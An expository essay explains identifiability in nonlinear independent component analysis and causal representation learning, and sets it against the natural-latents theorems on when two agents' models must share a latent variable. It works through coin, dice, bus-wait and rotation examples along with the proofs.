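# Identifiability in causal representation learning and the uniqueness of natural latents

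## What does it mean to recover a hidden variable?

A latent variable is a quantity in a statistical model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin or a pupil's ability in a model of exam marks. The variables people do observe are called observables. A model is identifiable when the distribution of the observables determines its latents, apart from some stated ambiguity such as the choice of units. Two bodies of theory address when this happens. In nonlinear independent component analysis and the younger field of causal representation learning, researchers assume that a true process with definite hidden variables generated the data, and study when a learner can recover those variables. The theory of natural latents concerns when two agents who make the same predictions must share a hidden variable, however different their models are internally, without assuming a true process.

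Identifiability and the uniqueness of natural latents both bear on whether a variable in one model can be found in another. A person's model of a room contains a variable called temperature. A finer model of the same room contains thousands of variables or more, perhaps the position and velocity of every molecule. For a gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, so the finer model contains it as a function of all of them, though it can't be determined from any single molecule. But physicists could work that out because they knew what the fine variables meant.

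*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a long series of numbers. Alice treats the numbers as rolls of one biased die, so her model has a variable for the die's bias. Bob uses a large neural network whose internal values have no labels. The question is whether anything in Bob's network corresponds to Alice's variable. The essay distinguishes this from the conceptually easier problem of reducing a network to a smaller equivalent circuit, and argues that most of the value lies in matching the network's internals to things people have concepts of. Anyone who wants a machine to act on human values faces the same difficulty, because people care about things like friends and trees, which are variables in their own models of the world. They cared about them long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

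### Models that generate data

A generative model produces an observation x by drawing values z for the latents from some distribution and passing them through a mixing function f, so that x = f(z), possibly with noise added. If x is the pixels of a photograph, z might include the object's shape, its colour and the direction of the light. The learner is given many values of x, but not f or z.

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a review of the field for statisticians, Moran and Aragam (2026) stress that fitting such a model can have two different aims, matching the distribution of x or getting f and z right. Matching the distribution is enough to generate convincing new pictures, but it is no evidence that f and z are right. For example, if a model has a latent temperature in Celsius, we can convert the latent to Fahrenheit and have the new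 mixing function begin by converting it back. The two models generate exactly the same data. Changing units is harmless, but the same construction works with any invertible transformation, including ones that mix temperature with all the other latents.

### The definition

Here θ denotes the mixing function and the distribution of the latents, which together specify a model, and P_θ denotes the resulting distribution over observables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a class of models as identifiable, in the strict sense, if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

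They illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because the long-run frequency of heads equals that parameter. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. No number of flips can distinguish these two pairs of values. A better estimation method would not help, because the problem lies in the class of models.

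Strict identifiability is usually too strong a requirement, so researchers weaken the conclusion. Two models in the class that give the same distribution over X need not be equal, but they must be equivalent under a specified relation, θ₁ ~ θ₂. The choice of relation determines how much such a theorem establishes. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on nonlinear independent component analysis, notes that the result is useful only if the equivalence class is narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

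*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) expresses the ambiguity in latents as a map between the latent spaces of two models, a and b, whose mixing functions f_a and f_b are one-to-one and reach the same set of observations. The map, f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a, takes each latent value in model a to the latent value in model b that produces the same observation. The models fit the data equally well exactly when this map turns a's distribution of latents into b's. An ambiguity therefore remains only if two permitted mixing functions can produce it and it carries one permitted latent distribution into another. A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by restricting the mixing function, the latent distribution, or both.

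### How much ambiguity is left

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) explains the common equivalences with an electrical circuit whose latents are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The first three examples below come from that paper. In the table, z is the true latent vector and ẑ is the recovered one.

| Ambiguity | What may happen to the latents | Example |
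|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | Their order changes and each is multiplied by a non-zero constant | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) |
| Permutation and component-wise invertible maps | Their order changes and each passes through its own invertible function | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) |
| Affine maps | ẑ = Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | Every recovered number is a different weighted sum of T, R, I and V |
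| Blocks up to an invertible map | A group of latents is scrambled internally, with nothing from outside the group | An object's shape and colour come back entangled, but free of the lighting |

The block version comes from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), which requires the recovered block to contain "all and only information" about the true one. The word "only" matters because it excludes information about latents outside the block. If the block consisted of every latent in the model, there would be nothing to exclude, and any one-to-one mixing function would satisfy the definition trivially.

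The table runs roughly from strong to weak, but component-wise and affine recovery can't be ranked against each other. Both relax recovery up to permutation and scaling, and neither implies the other, because tanh T is not an affine function of T and a weighted sum of four latents mixes them together. Under component-wise recovery, temperature occupies one coordinate, on a distorted scale. Under affine recovery, it may be spread across all the coordinates, but some weighted sum of them recovers it. Under block recovery, temperature is somewhere inside the block, and the function that extracts it could take any form.

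Whether it is enough to recover a latent up to some ambiguity depends on how the latent will be used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe two laboratories that fit different but equivalent models to the same data. If each laboratory sets a latent to the value c and generates an observation, the observations will generally differ, because c has no fixed meaning across the two models. If they instead test whether a latent is independent of some observed variable, they will agree, provided that the remaining ambiguity is only component-wise, because rescaling a latent does not affect independence.

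These definitions assume as many recovered coordinates as true latents, which doesn't fit a person facing a much finer model. Joshi and colleagues extend them to require only that some subset of the coordinates recover some subset of the latents. The extended definitions still don't cover a latent that is encoded jointly by several coordinates. For example, a code may represent voltage as √(a₁² + a₂²), where neither a₁ nor a₂ alone predicts it. The temperature of a gas is similar, but depends on vastly more terms.

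It is also unclear which latents to look for. Two physical laws relate the four circuit quantities, so only two can vary freely. A model with only T and I is as correct as a model with all four, and the representation doesn't determine which description a person should prefer.

### One coin, five quantities

The theory of natural latents uses a few measures from information theory, and one example can illustrate them all. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random without looking and flips it twice. The latent Λ is the identity of the coin, and the observables X1 and X2 are the results of the two flips.

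The flips are dependent. They agree 82% of the time, so a first head raises the chance of a second from 50% to 82%. But once we know which coin it is, the first flip doesn't help predict the second. The flips are conditionally independent given Λ: P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ).

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. Each flip, taken alone, is as likely to be heads as tails, so H(X1) = 1 bit, and H(Λ) is also 1 bit. Conditional entropy, H(A | B), is the average uncertainty that remains about A after learning B. After one flip, the remaining uncertainty about the coin is H(Λ | X1) = 0.47 bits. H(A | B) is zero exactly when A is a function of B.

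Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, so I(Λ; X1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The mutual information between the two flips is only 0.32 bits, because each flip is a noisy indicator of the coin. Once the coin is known, the mutual information between the flips is zero.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)] is the average penalty, in bits, for using Q when the truth is P. Suppose Q assigns probability 0.25 to each of the four outcomes, as if the flips were independent tosses of a fair coin. The true probabilities are 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails and 0.09 for each mixed pair. The divergence is 0.32 bits, which equals the mutual information found earlier because mutual information is the penalty for treating two variables as independent.

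### Values, parameters and translations

The bag also shows why "recovering a latent" is ambiguous. It can mean learning the model's parameters or learning the latent's value in a particular draw. Suppose a statistician knows that the two coins are equally likely to be drawn but doesn't know their biases, and records many pairs of flips, each from a fresh draw. Half of all flips are heads and 41% of pairs are double heads, so the biases must add up to 1 and their squares to 0.82. The biases are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the parameters identifiable up to which coin gets which name. But if a particular pair comes out heads then tails, the two coins are equally likely to have produced it, and further draws from the bag won't change that.

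Noise has the same effect in continuous models. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that when x = As and there is no noise, anyone who knows the matrix A can invert it to recover the latents s, but with noise they can recover only a probability distribution over s. Much of the theory assumes an invertible, noiseless mixing function f, so a result about f is also a result about the latents z.

This work descends from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlated measurements by a few underlying factors. Factor analysis has a well-known defect, which is that normally distributed factors can be rotated without changing the fit. Independent component analysis removed this ambiguity by assuming that the factors are independent and not normally distributed. It became a standard tool for source separation, which recovers the original signals from several recordings that mix them.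 Causal representation learning allows nonlinear mixing and latents that influence one another, and tries to recover those influences as well.

The discussion so far assumes that there is a true z to recover. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that this means taking the philosophical position that the latents are objectively real and that the model class contains the true process. Translating between models requires neither assumption. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) restates one such result for language models: if two models assign identical probabilities to every next token, their final-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map. The representations must have equal dimension, and at least one model must use all its dimensions. The probabilities must also match exactly. However small the KL divergence between two models is,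 there may be no linear map that even roughly turns one model's representations into the other's.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, seek a translation between latents while assuming much less about their form. They start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that theories with the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structure, and ask which concepts can still survive a change of world model, as Newtonian gravity survives within general relativity. In their setup, Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide them into parts, X1 and X2. Each may otherwise use any latents that account for all the dependence between the parts.

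The theory depends on two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the observables are independent once the latent is known. Redundancy means that the latent can be worked out from each observable alone. The coin in the bag is a perfect mediator between two flips, but it fails redundancy badly, by 0.47 bits. Larger observables can come closer to satisfying redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

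A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent, and temperature is their standard example. Any one sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives a precise estimate of its temperature. Once you have that estimate, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about the state of another some distance away. If a person's concept of temperature meets both conditions over a pair of chunks, then by their theorem any set of variables in the finer model that mediates between those chunks must contain it, possibly along with much else.

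## Why do observations alone leave the hidden variables undetermined?

The rotation problem in factor analysis shows that hidden variables can be undetermined even when the mixing is linear. Suppose pupils' verbal and numerical abilities, z1 and z2, are independent standard normal variables, and their exam marks are x = Az for some matrix A. The joint density of the abilities is proportional to exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the pair leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45° gives new latents (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z2 − z1)/√2, which we might call general ability and a leaning towards numbers. If we undo the rotation in the mixing matrix, the new model gives exactly the same distribution of marks. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that, apart from its means, a normal distribution contains no information beyond its covariances, and n observables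 have only about n²/2 of these, too few to determine the n² unknown entries of A.

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this exception is genuine and not an artefact of the proofs. For other distributions, rotating the latents usually makes them dependent. If both abilities are uniform between −1 and 1, the pairs fill a square, and a 45° turn makes it a diamond. A pupil with the highest possible general ability must then have no leaning, so the rotated latents are dependent and can be rejected if independence is required. Pierre Comon published the theorem behind linear independent component analysis in 1994, building on work by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich in the 1950s. It shows that for any number of independent sources, at most one of them normal, the data determine an invertible A up to the order and scale of the sources. One normal source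 is allowed because a rotation goes undetected only when it mixes normal sources with each other, which takes at least two.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities. Standardising the data leaves only an orthogonal matrix A unknown. If both the sources and the mixtures are independent, the log density of the mixtures has no cross-derivatives, so AᵀDA must be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log densities. For non-normal sources these derivatives vary, so we can choose a point where they all differ. The eigenvectors of D are then unique up to order and sign, so A can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. For standard normal sources, D is always a multiple of the identity, so AᵀDA is diagonal for every orthogonal A.

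### Two constructions of false latents

With nonlinear mixing, we can at best recover the latents component-wise, which would be acceptable. But independence doesn't guarantee even that, because mixtures of the true latents can also be independent.

Darmois gave the first construction in the early 1950s, and Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, set it out for n variables. For two observables it is

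y1 = P(X1 ≤ x1), y2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).

The first step replaces x1 with its percentile, y1, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The second replaces x2 with y2, its percentile among cases with the same x1. Whatever x1 is, y2 is also uniform, so it is independent of y1. With more observables, we take each one's percentile given all the earlier ones.

Suppose a traveller waits a time z1 for one bus and then z2 for another, where the waits are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. We record the total wait, x1 = z1 + z2, and the second wait, x2 = z2. Given the total, the second wait is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and that total. The construction therefore gives y1 = 1 − (1 + x1)e^(−x1), a rescaled version of the total, and y2 = x2/x1, the second bus's share of it. These two variables are independent, and applying −ln(1 − y) to each gives them the same exponential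 distribution as the true waits. So a model that uses these transformed versions of total and share as its latents fits the records perfectly, and its latents have exactly the right distribution. Linear analysis would have excluded this model because it computes x2 as the product of total and share, which is nonlinear.

If we start with x2 instead, the same construction recovers the two true waits, each on a distorted scale. But we cannot tell from the records that this order is better, so choosing it would be luck. As Gresele and colleagues point out, the construction also returns independent variables when the true latents are dependent, so its output is not evidence that the causes are independent. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, describe the result as absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component. Requiring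 non-normal latents no longer helps either, because rescaling each variable can give it any continuous distribution.

The other construction works on the latents directly. Write a standard normal pair in polar coordinates, with radius r and angle φ. The angle is uniform and independent of the radius. Now turn each point by an angle α(r) that depends on its radius:

(z1′, z2′) = (r cos(φ + α(r)), r sin(φ + α(r))).

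Rotating each point (z1, z2) by an angle α(r) that depends only on its radius r leaves the angle uniform at every radius, so the new pair is again standard normal. If α(r) = 90° × r², and z1 rises from 1 to 2 while z2 stays at 0, the new pair follows a spiral from (0, 1) through (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.73) to (2, 0). Changing one true latent therefore changes both false ones, although the distribution of the data stays the same.

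The twist works for any independent latents with continuous distributions, because we can convert them to normal latents through their percentiles, twist them, and convert them back. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes a version for latents uniform in a cube, in which the twist acts only inside a ball and leaves everything else fixed. Someone who knew the true latents for every observation outside the ball still couldn't detect it.

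Neither construction loses any information. In the bus example, the first wait is the total multiplied by one minus the share, so a person who already had the concept of the first wait could compute it from the false latents. The data don't determine how to divide the information into separate variables. A human concept may therefore be fully encoded in the latents without matching any single coordinate, like the jointly encoded voltage in the circuit example.

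*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) shows how to build families of such solutions, and proves that there are always infinitely many if the mixing function is unrestricted. Hyvärinen qualifies the 1999 journal version in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, by noting that the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure. The constructions treat each observation as an independent draw from one distribution. Later sections cover the additional information that time segments, labels, interventions and several views of the same thing provide.

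### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

These results were two decades old when machine-learning researchers began trying to learn the factors behind unlabelled pictures. They called a representation disentangled if each coordinate tracked one factor, such as an object's size or colour. The leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a picture into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Most were designed to make those numbers independent of one another.

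*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that observations alone cannot identify the latents in general. For two or more independent latents z with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z. A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is therefore completely entangled with respect to f(z), and a learner who sees only the pictures can't know which set of latents generated them. The paper acknowledges earlier work on nonlinear independent component analysis and adds that the entanglement can be total.

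The researchers trained six methods at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of more than 12,000 models. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights. Four of the data sets were existing collections of images with known factors, and the other three were versions of one of these with random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. Because the factors were known, the researchers could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

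The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A model with a bad setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a better seed. To test whether good settings carry over, Locatello and colleagues picked the best-scoring setting on one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model on another. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same data set and measure, 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when both changed. They found no reliable way to identify good runs without labels.

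I would not read the variation between seeds as a direct confirmation of the theorem.

 

Training can also end at different imperfect solutions for reasons unrelated to identifiability. Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but they acknowledged that real data may have structure that a suitably built learner could exploit. They advised stating any assumptions about such structure, and any supervision, openly.

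### Restricting the mixing or the latents

Restricting the mixing function or the latent distribution can rule out these false solutions. The impossibility results are for essentially unrestricted mixing functions, so they don't apply to narrower classes.

Some restrictions help much more than others. Buchholz and colleagues prove that conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, make the latents identifiable up to shifts, order, sign and a common scale, under mild conditions on the densities and with at most one normally distributed latent. Volume-preserving maps leave the latents unidentifiable, even if we know their distribution. They compare conformal maps to moving a rigid solid, which you can only turn and shift, and volume-preserving maps to moving a fluid, which you can also stir. The radius-dependent rotation is a kind of stirring. Conformal maps are a narrow class, however. From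 a space of three or more dimensions to itself, the only ones are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and inversions.

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, restrict which latents affect which observables but leave the form of the functions open. Their main assumption, structural sparsity, is that for every latent there is some set of observables whose only common cause is that latent. Suppose x1 depends on z1 and z2, x2 on z2 and z3, and x3 on z1 and z3. Then x1 and x3 share only z1, x1 and x2 share only z2, and x2 and x3 share only z3. The bus records violate this assumption because the first wait affects only the total, which the second wait also affects.

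The learner must also choose a model with no more links between latents and observables than the true process has. The true process in the example has six links. If we mix z1 and z2, x1 still depends on two latents, but x2 and x3 now depend on three each, for a total of eight links. Under these and some technical conditions, the theorem gives component-wise recovery. The same idea removes the rotation ambiguity for normal sources with linear mixing, because rotating the mixing matrix leaves it with fewer zeros.

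Counting links is not always enough. The Darmois construction applied to these three observables gives a triangular pattern, in which x1 depends on one false latent, x2 on two and x3 on three, for a total of six links, the same as the true process. One of the technical conditions excludes this solution by forbidding exact cancellations. Under the Darmois solution, z1 and z2 both vary with the second false latent, but their effects on x1 cancel, so x1 does not. The construction produces this cancellation for any smooth mixing with the true process's pattern of links, although Zheng and colleagues present the condition as ruling out ill-posed special cases. With four latents in a similar ring, the true process has eight links and the Darmois solution has nine or ten, so counting links is enough to reject it.

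Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, extend the theorem to cases with more observables than latents, where structural sparsity is easier to satisfy. For example, a picture may have millions of pixels but only dozens of concepts, and a few well-placed pixels are enough to single out each concept. They concede that the assumption may fail for heavily entangled processes, such as a few speakers in a crowded room. In the 2022 theorem, a single latent that violates structural sparsity removes the guarantee for all of them.

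*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) restricts both the latents and the mixing function. The latents follow a Gaussian mixture, so they fall into overlapping clusters, each with a normal distribution. The mixing function is piecewise affine, like a neural network built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result doesn't require knowing the number of clusters or which cluster produced an observation. If the mixing function is also continuous and one-to-one, the data determine both the function and the latents' distribution up to an affine map.

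Kivva and colleagues show that the result needs both restrictions. Where the mixing function is affine, the data follow an affinely distorted piece of the mixture, and the density of a Gaussian mixture is so smooth that a small piece of it determines the whole. Some form of invertibility also matters. For example, three clusters of equal size and spread produce identical data under the mixing function |z| whether they are centred at −2, −1 and 3 or at −2, 1 and 3, even though no affine map turns one set of clusters into the other.

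To separate the individual latents, Kivva and colleagues also need the latents to be independent within each cluster and their variances to change by different ratios between some pair of clusters. Suppose z1 and z2 both have variance 1 in one cluster, while in another z1 has variance 1 and z2 has variance 4. A 45° rotation leaves the shape of the first cluster unchanged, because it is round, but makes the latents correlated in the second. The hidden cluster serves much the same purpose as an observed label in other theorems.

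Models of this kind can approximate any distribution, so their restrictions don't worsen the fit, which Kivva and colleagues count as an advantage. But a good fit is then no evidence that the true process belongs to the class. They also note that the networks people use are estimators and may not reflect realistic assumptions about how the data arose. When Kivva and colleagues trained one such model ten times on images of handwritten digits, the latents from different runs had a correlation of about 0.7 on the stricter of two measures and above 0.9 on the looser one. This is decent evidence that the latents are stable, but they could be stable without being the true ones.

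### A disputed theorem

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, proposed a condition weaker than independence, called independent support. It requires every combination of the latents' possible values to be possible, though some combinations may be much rarer than others. For two latents that each range over an interval, the possible pairs must fill a rectangle. The weaker condition is attractive because real factors are often correlated. Their uniqueness theorem, as restated by Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2021) in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, covered continuous representations that carry the same information and take values in a closed, bounded region. If one of them had independent support, it was supposed to be unique up to reordering and invertible functions of each coordinate.

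Ghosh and colleagues refuted this with a radius-dependent rotation, which satisfies every stated assumption but makes the conclusion false. Their latents are uniform on the square [−1, 1]², and the observables are an invertible linear function of them. The false representation leaves points further than c from the centre fixed and rotates a point at a smaller distance r by the angle a(r − c). With their values, a = 3.6 and c = 0.9, a point at r = 0.45 turns by about 93°, so the two latents nearly swap roles there, while points further out turn less. The map is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so no information is lost, and the possible values still fill the same square.

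The gap arises because independent support constrains only the outline of the region, and a map can rearrange the interior while keeping the outline fixed. Wang and Jordan acknowledged the problem and in February 2022 posted a revision with an extra assumption about how two alternative representations relate. Ghosh and colleagues doubted that this solved it, because it was unclear what the assumption meant for the data-generating process or whether anyone could test it. The same questions arise for the sparsity theorem's ban on cancellations, since it too concerns the relation between the true latents and a rival set.

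## When is a natural latent unique?

The theorems on nonlinear mixing restrict the process that generated the data. Wentworth and Lorell instead place conditions on how a latent relates to the observables, and leave the rest of the model unrestricted. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latents Bob uses. Either latent may consist of many variables.

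In this example, a box contains four dice. The first has the numbers 1 to 6 on its faces, the second 7 to 12, the third 13 to 18 and the fourth 19 to 24. Someone draws a die at random and rolls it twice, and the observables X1 and X2 are the two results. Alice's latent is the identity of the die, and Bob's is unknown.

### What Alice and Bob must share

Alice and Bob's agreement on probabilities needs to cover only X1 and X2. They may observe other things too, and disagree about all of them. (Even small disagreements about X1 and X2 can cause trouble, which a later section takes up.)

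They must also agree on how to divide what they see into X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, though the proofs don't require it. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and two newspapers both report both results accurately. If X1 is everything in one newspaper and X2 is everything in the other, each part reveals both results, and the pair of results is a natural latent with an entropy of 2 bits. Now keep the same four reports, with the same probabilities, but let X1 be both reports on the first coin and X2 both reports on the second. The parts are then independent, and only a constant can be worked out from each of them. Two agents who divide the same data differently can end up with different natural latents, and the theorems don't specify which division to use.

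Finally, each agent's latents must account for all the dependence between X1 and X2. This is a condition on the agent's own model, so we can check it without experimenting on the world. The condition excludes models in which X1 influences X2 directly and the latent carries only part of the dependence.

In the notation of information theory, Λ is a mediator if

I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0,

and it is a redund if

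H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0.

Redundancy means that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1 for some functions f1 and f2. (Another version of the theory allows latents that the observables determine only noisily.) The table applies both conditions to four possible latents for the dice, with all quantities in bits.

| Latent | Dependence left between the rolls | Doubt about the latent after the first roll | Doubt about the latent after the second roll |
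|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the die | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity of the die, and whether the first roll was even | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the die's numbers are above 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A constant | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the identity of the die satisfies both conditions. If we add the parity of the first roll, we still have a mediator, but the second roll carries no information about that parity. Whether the numbers are above 12 is a redund, but it leaves two dice possible, so the first roll still helps to predict the second.

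### A mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and R is a redund over the same observables, then R is a function of Λ, even if the two latents have nothing else in common.

For variables with finitely many values, we can prove this by contradiction. Suppose some value of Λ allowed both R = r and R = r′. Given that value, X1 could take a value that implies R = r with positive probability, and X2 could take a value that implies R = r′ with positive probability. Mediation makes X1 and X2 independent given Λ, so both would happen together with positive probability, which redundancy forbids. In the dice example, if Bob's latent allowed both the first die and the second, he would have to give a 3 followed by a 9 a positive probability. But Alice gives that sequence a probability of zero, and Bob agrees with her about the distribution of the observables.

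A proof with entropies covers the approximate case as well. First, we split the remaining uncertainty about R, once we know Λ, into the part that X1 would remove and the part that it wouldn't:

H(R | Λ) = I(R; X1 | Λ) + H(R | Λ, X1) ≤ I(R; X1 | Λ) + H(R | X1).

The inequality holds because knowing Λ as well as X1 can't increase the uncertainty about R. Next, we bound the information that R and X1 share given Λ. Putting X2 alongside R can only increase that information, and the chain rule then splits the total in two:

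I(R; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(R, X2; X1 | Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(R; X1 | Λ, X2) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R | X2).

The last step uses the fact that X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than X2 has left. Combining the two lines gives

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

When all three terms on the right are zero, Λ determines R. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the uncertainty about R is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound by manipulating Bayesian networks, graphs that show how a joint distribution factorises.

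The proof treats R, Λ, X1 and X2 as variables with one joint distribution, although R may belong to Alice's model and Λ to Bob's. This causes no difficulty in the exact case, because Alice's redund is f1(X1), and Bob's model contains X1 and therefore f1(X1). Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the observables, so if f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1 in her model, the same is true in his.

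The theorem needs at least two observables. With only one, X1, there is no dependence to account for, so a constant counts as a mediator. X1 itself counts as a redund, but a constant doesn't determine X1. With more than two observables, any pair is enough. A latent that makes all of them independent makes each pair independent, so we can apply the inequality to whichever two give the smallest errors.

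### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell test the bound on the two batches of 1,000 flips from the first section. The mediator Λ is the coin's bias, and R is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines R exactly, while the second leaves the 0.058 bits of uncertainty given earlier. They computed this figure by summing over all of the roughly one million possible pairs of head counts.

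A rough estimate gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The second batch therefore leaves substantial uncertainty about the majority outcome in the first batch only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. A uniformly distributed bias falls in that range 6% of the time, and the uncertainty there is close to 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

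If we use 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about R given the bias by 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But one of the two errors is zero, so the inequality with separate terms gives 0.058. The true value is lower still, at about 0.041 bits, because knowing the bias exactly leaves less uncertainty about R than estimating it from a batch. The first bound is almost three times the true value, and the second is about 1.4 times.

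The bias and the majority are different latents, and neither is an exact natural latent. The majority is a poor mediator. If the first batch has 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, a much more precise prediction than we could make knowing only that most flips were heads. The bias is a real number, and no finite batch determines it exactly.

### Smallest mediator, largest redund

Suppose a latent Λ satisfies both conditions. Every mediator determines Λ because Λ is a redund, so no mediator contains less information. Λ also determines every redund because it is a mediator, so no redund contains more. If Λ′ is another natural latent over the same observables, Λ and Λ′ determine each other, so they can differ only by an invertible function, which is a relabelling. For example, Alice might call the dice A, B, C and D while Bob uses the average of each die's faces, 3.5, 9.5, 15.5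 and 21.5.

These corollaries also hold approximately. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error of Λ plus twice the redundancy error of Λ′, and the same bound holds with Λ and Λ′ swapped. An earlier essay, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, proves all three properties in this form. It also suggests that uniqueness makes such a latent a good focal point for communication, because agents who look for one separately will find the same one.

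Relabelling here means applying an invertible function to the whole latent, however many parts it has, so uniqueness up to relabelling is weaker than component-wise identifiability. Suppose Λ consists of two numbers. The radius-dependent rotation from the previous section, which scrambles two latents without losing information, is an invertible function of the pair, so the scrambled pair is just as good a natural latent as the original. The theorem therefore determines the information that X1 and X2 share, but not how to divide it into separate variables. In this respect it is closer to block identifiability. It doesn't assume a true process or restrict the mixing function, which is a considerable advantage when we know nothing about how Bob's model works.

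### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's latent mediates between X1 and X2. Then she can guarantee that it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever latent he uses under the shared assumptions, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One direction is immediate. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, and if Alice's is a redund, Bob's determines it.

For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell consider two odd but permissible choices for Bob's latent. The first is X1 itself, which is allowed because X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, X1 must determine her latent. The second is X2, which by the same argument must also determine her latent. Together, these requirements are exactly the redundancy condition.

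The guarantee fails for the second latent in the table, the identity of the die together with the parity of the first roll. This latent is a mediator, and Alice might use it. If Bob's latent is the second roll, however, he can recover the die but not the parity.

The guarantee of translation doesn't imply that Alice's latent mediates, so we have to assume it. A constant always translates, because it is a function of anything Bob might use, but it is worthless as a concept. Whether the die's numbers are above 12 also translates, and so does every other redund. Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as the only ones that guarantee translation, but this is true only among latents that mediate. Without that restriction, the latents guaranteed to translate are the redunds.

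I think the most useful part of the result, for someone who wants to find a human concept in a finer model, is that the two conditions apply to different things. The person's concept has to be redundant and the finer model has to mediate, so the concept need not capture everything that the two observables share. A person who cares only about whether the numbers are above 12 is sure to find that fact in Bob's latents, even though it is a poor summary of the dice.

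The necessity half of the theorem concerns a guarantee that must hold for every possible Bob. If Alice's latent is not redundant, some permissible model lacks it, but Bob's actual model may still contain it. For example, Bob might keep a record of the first roll, in which case he has the parity.

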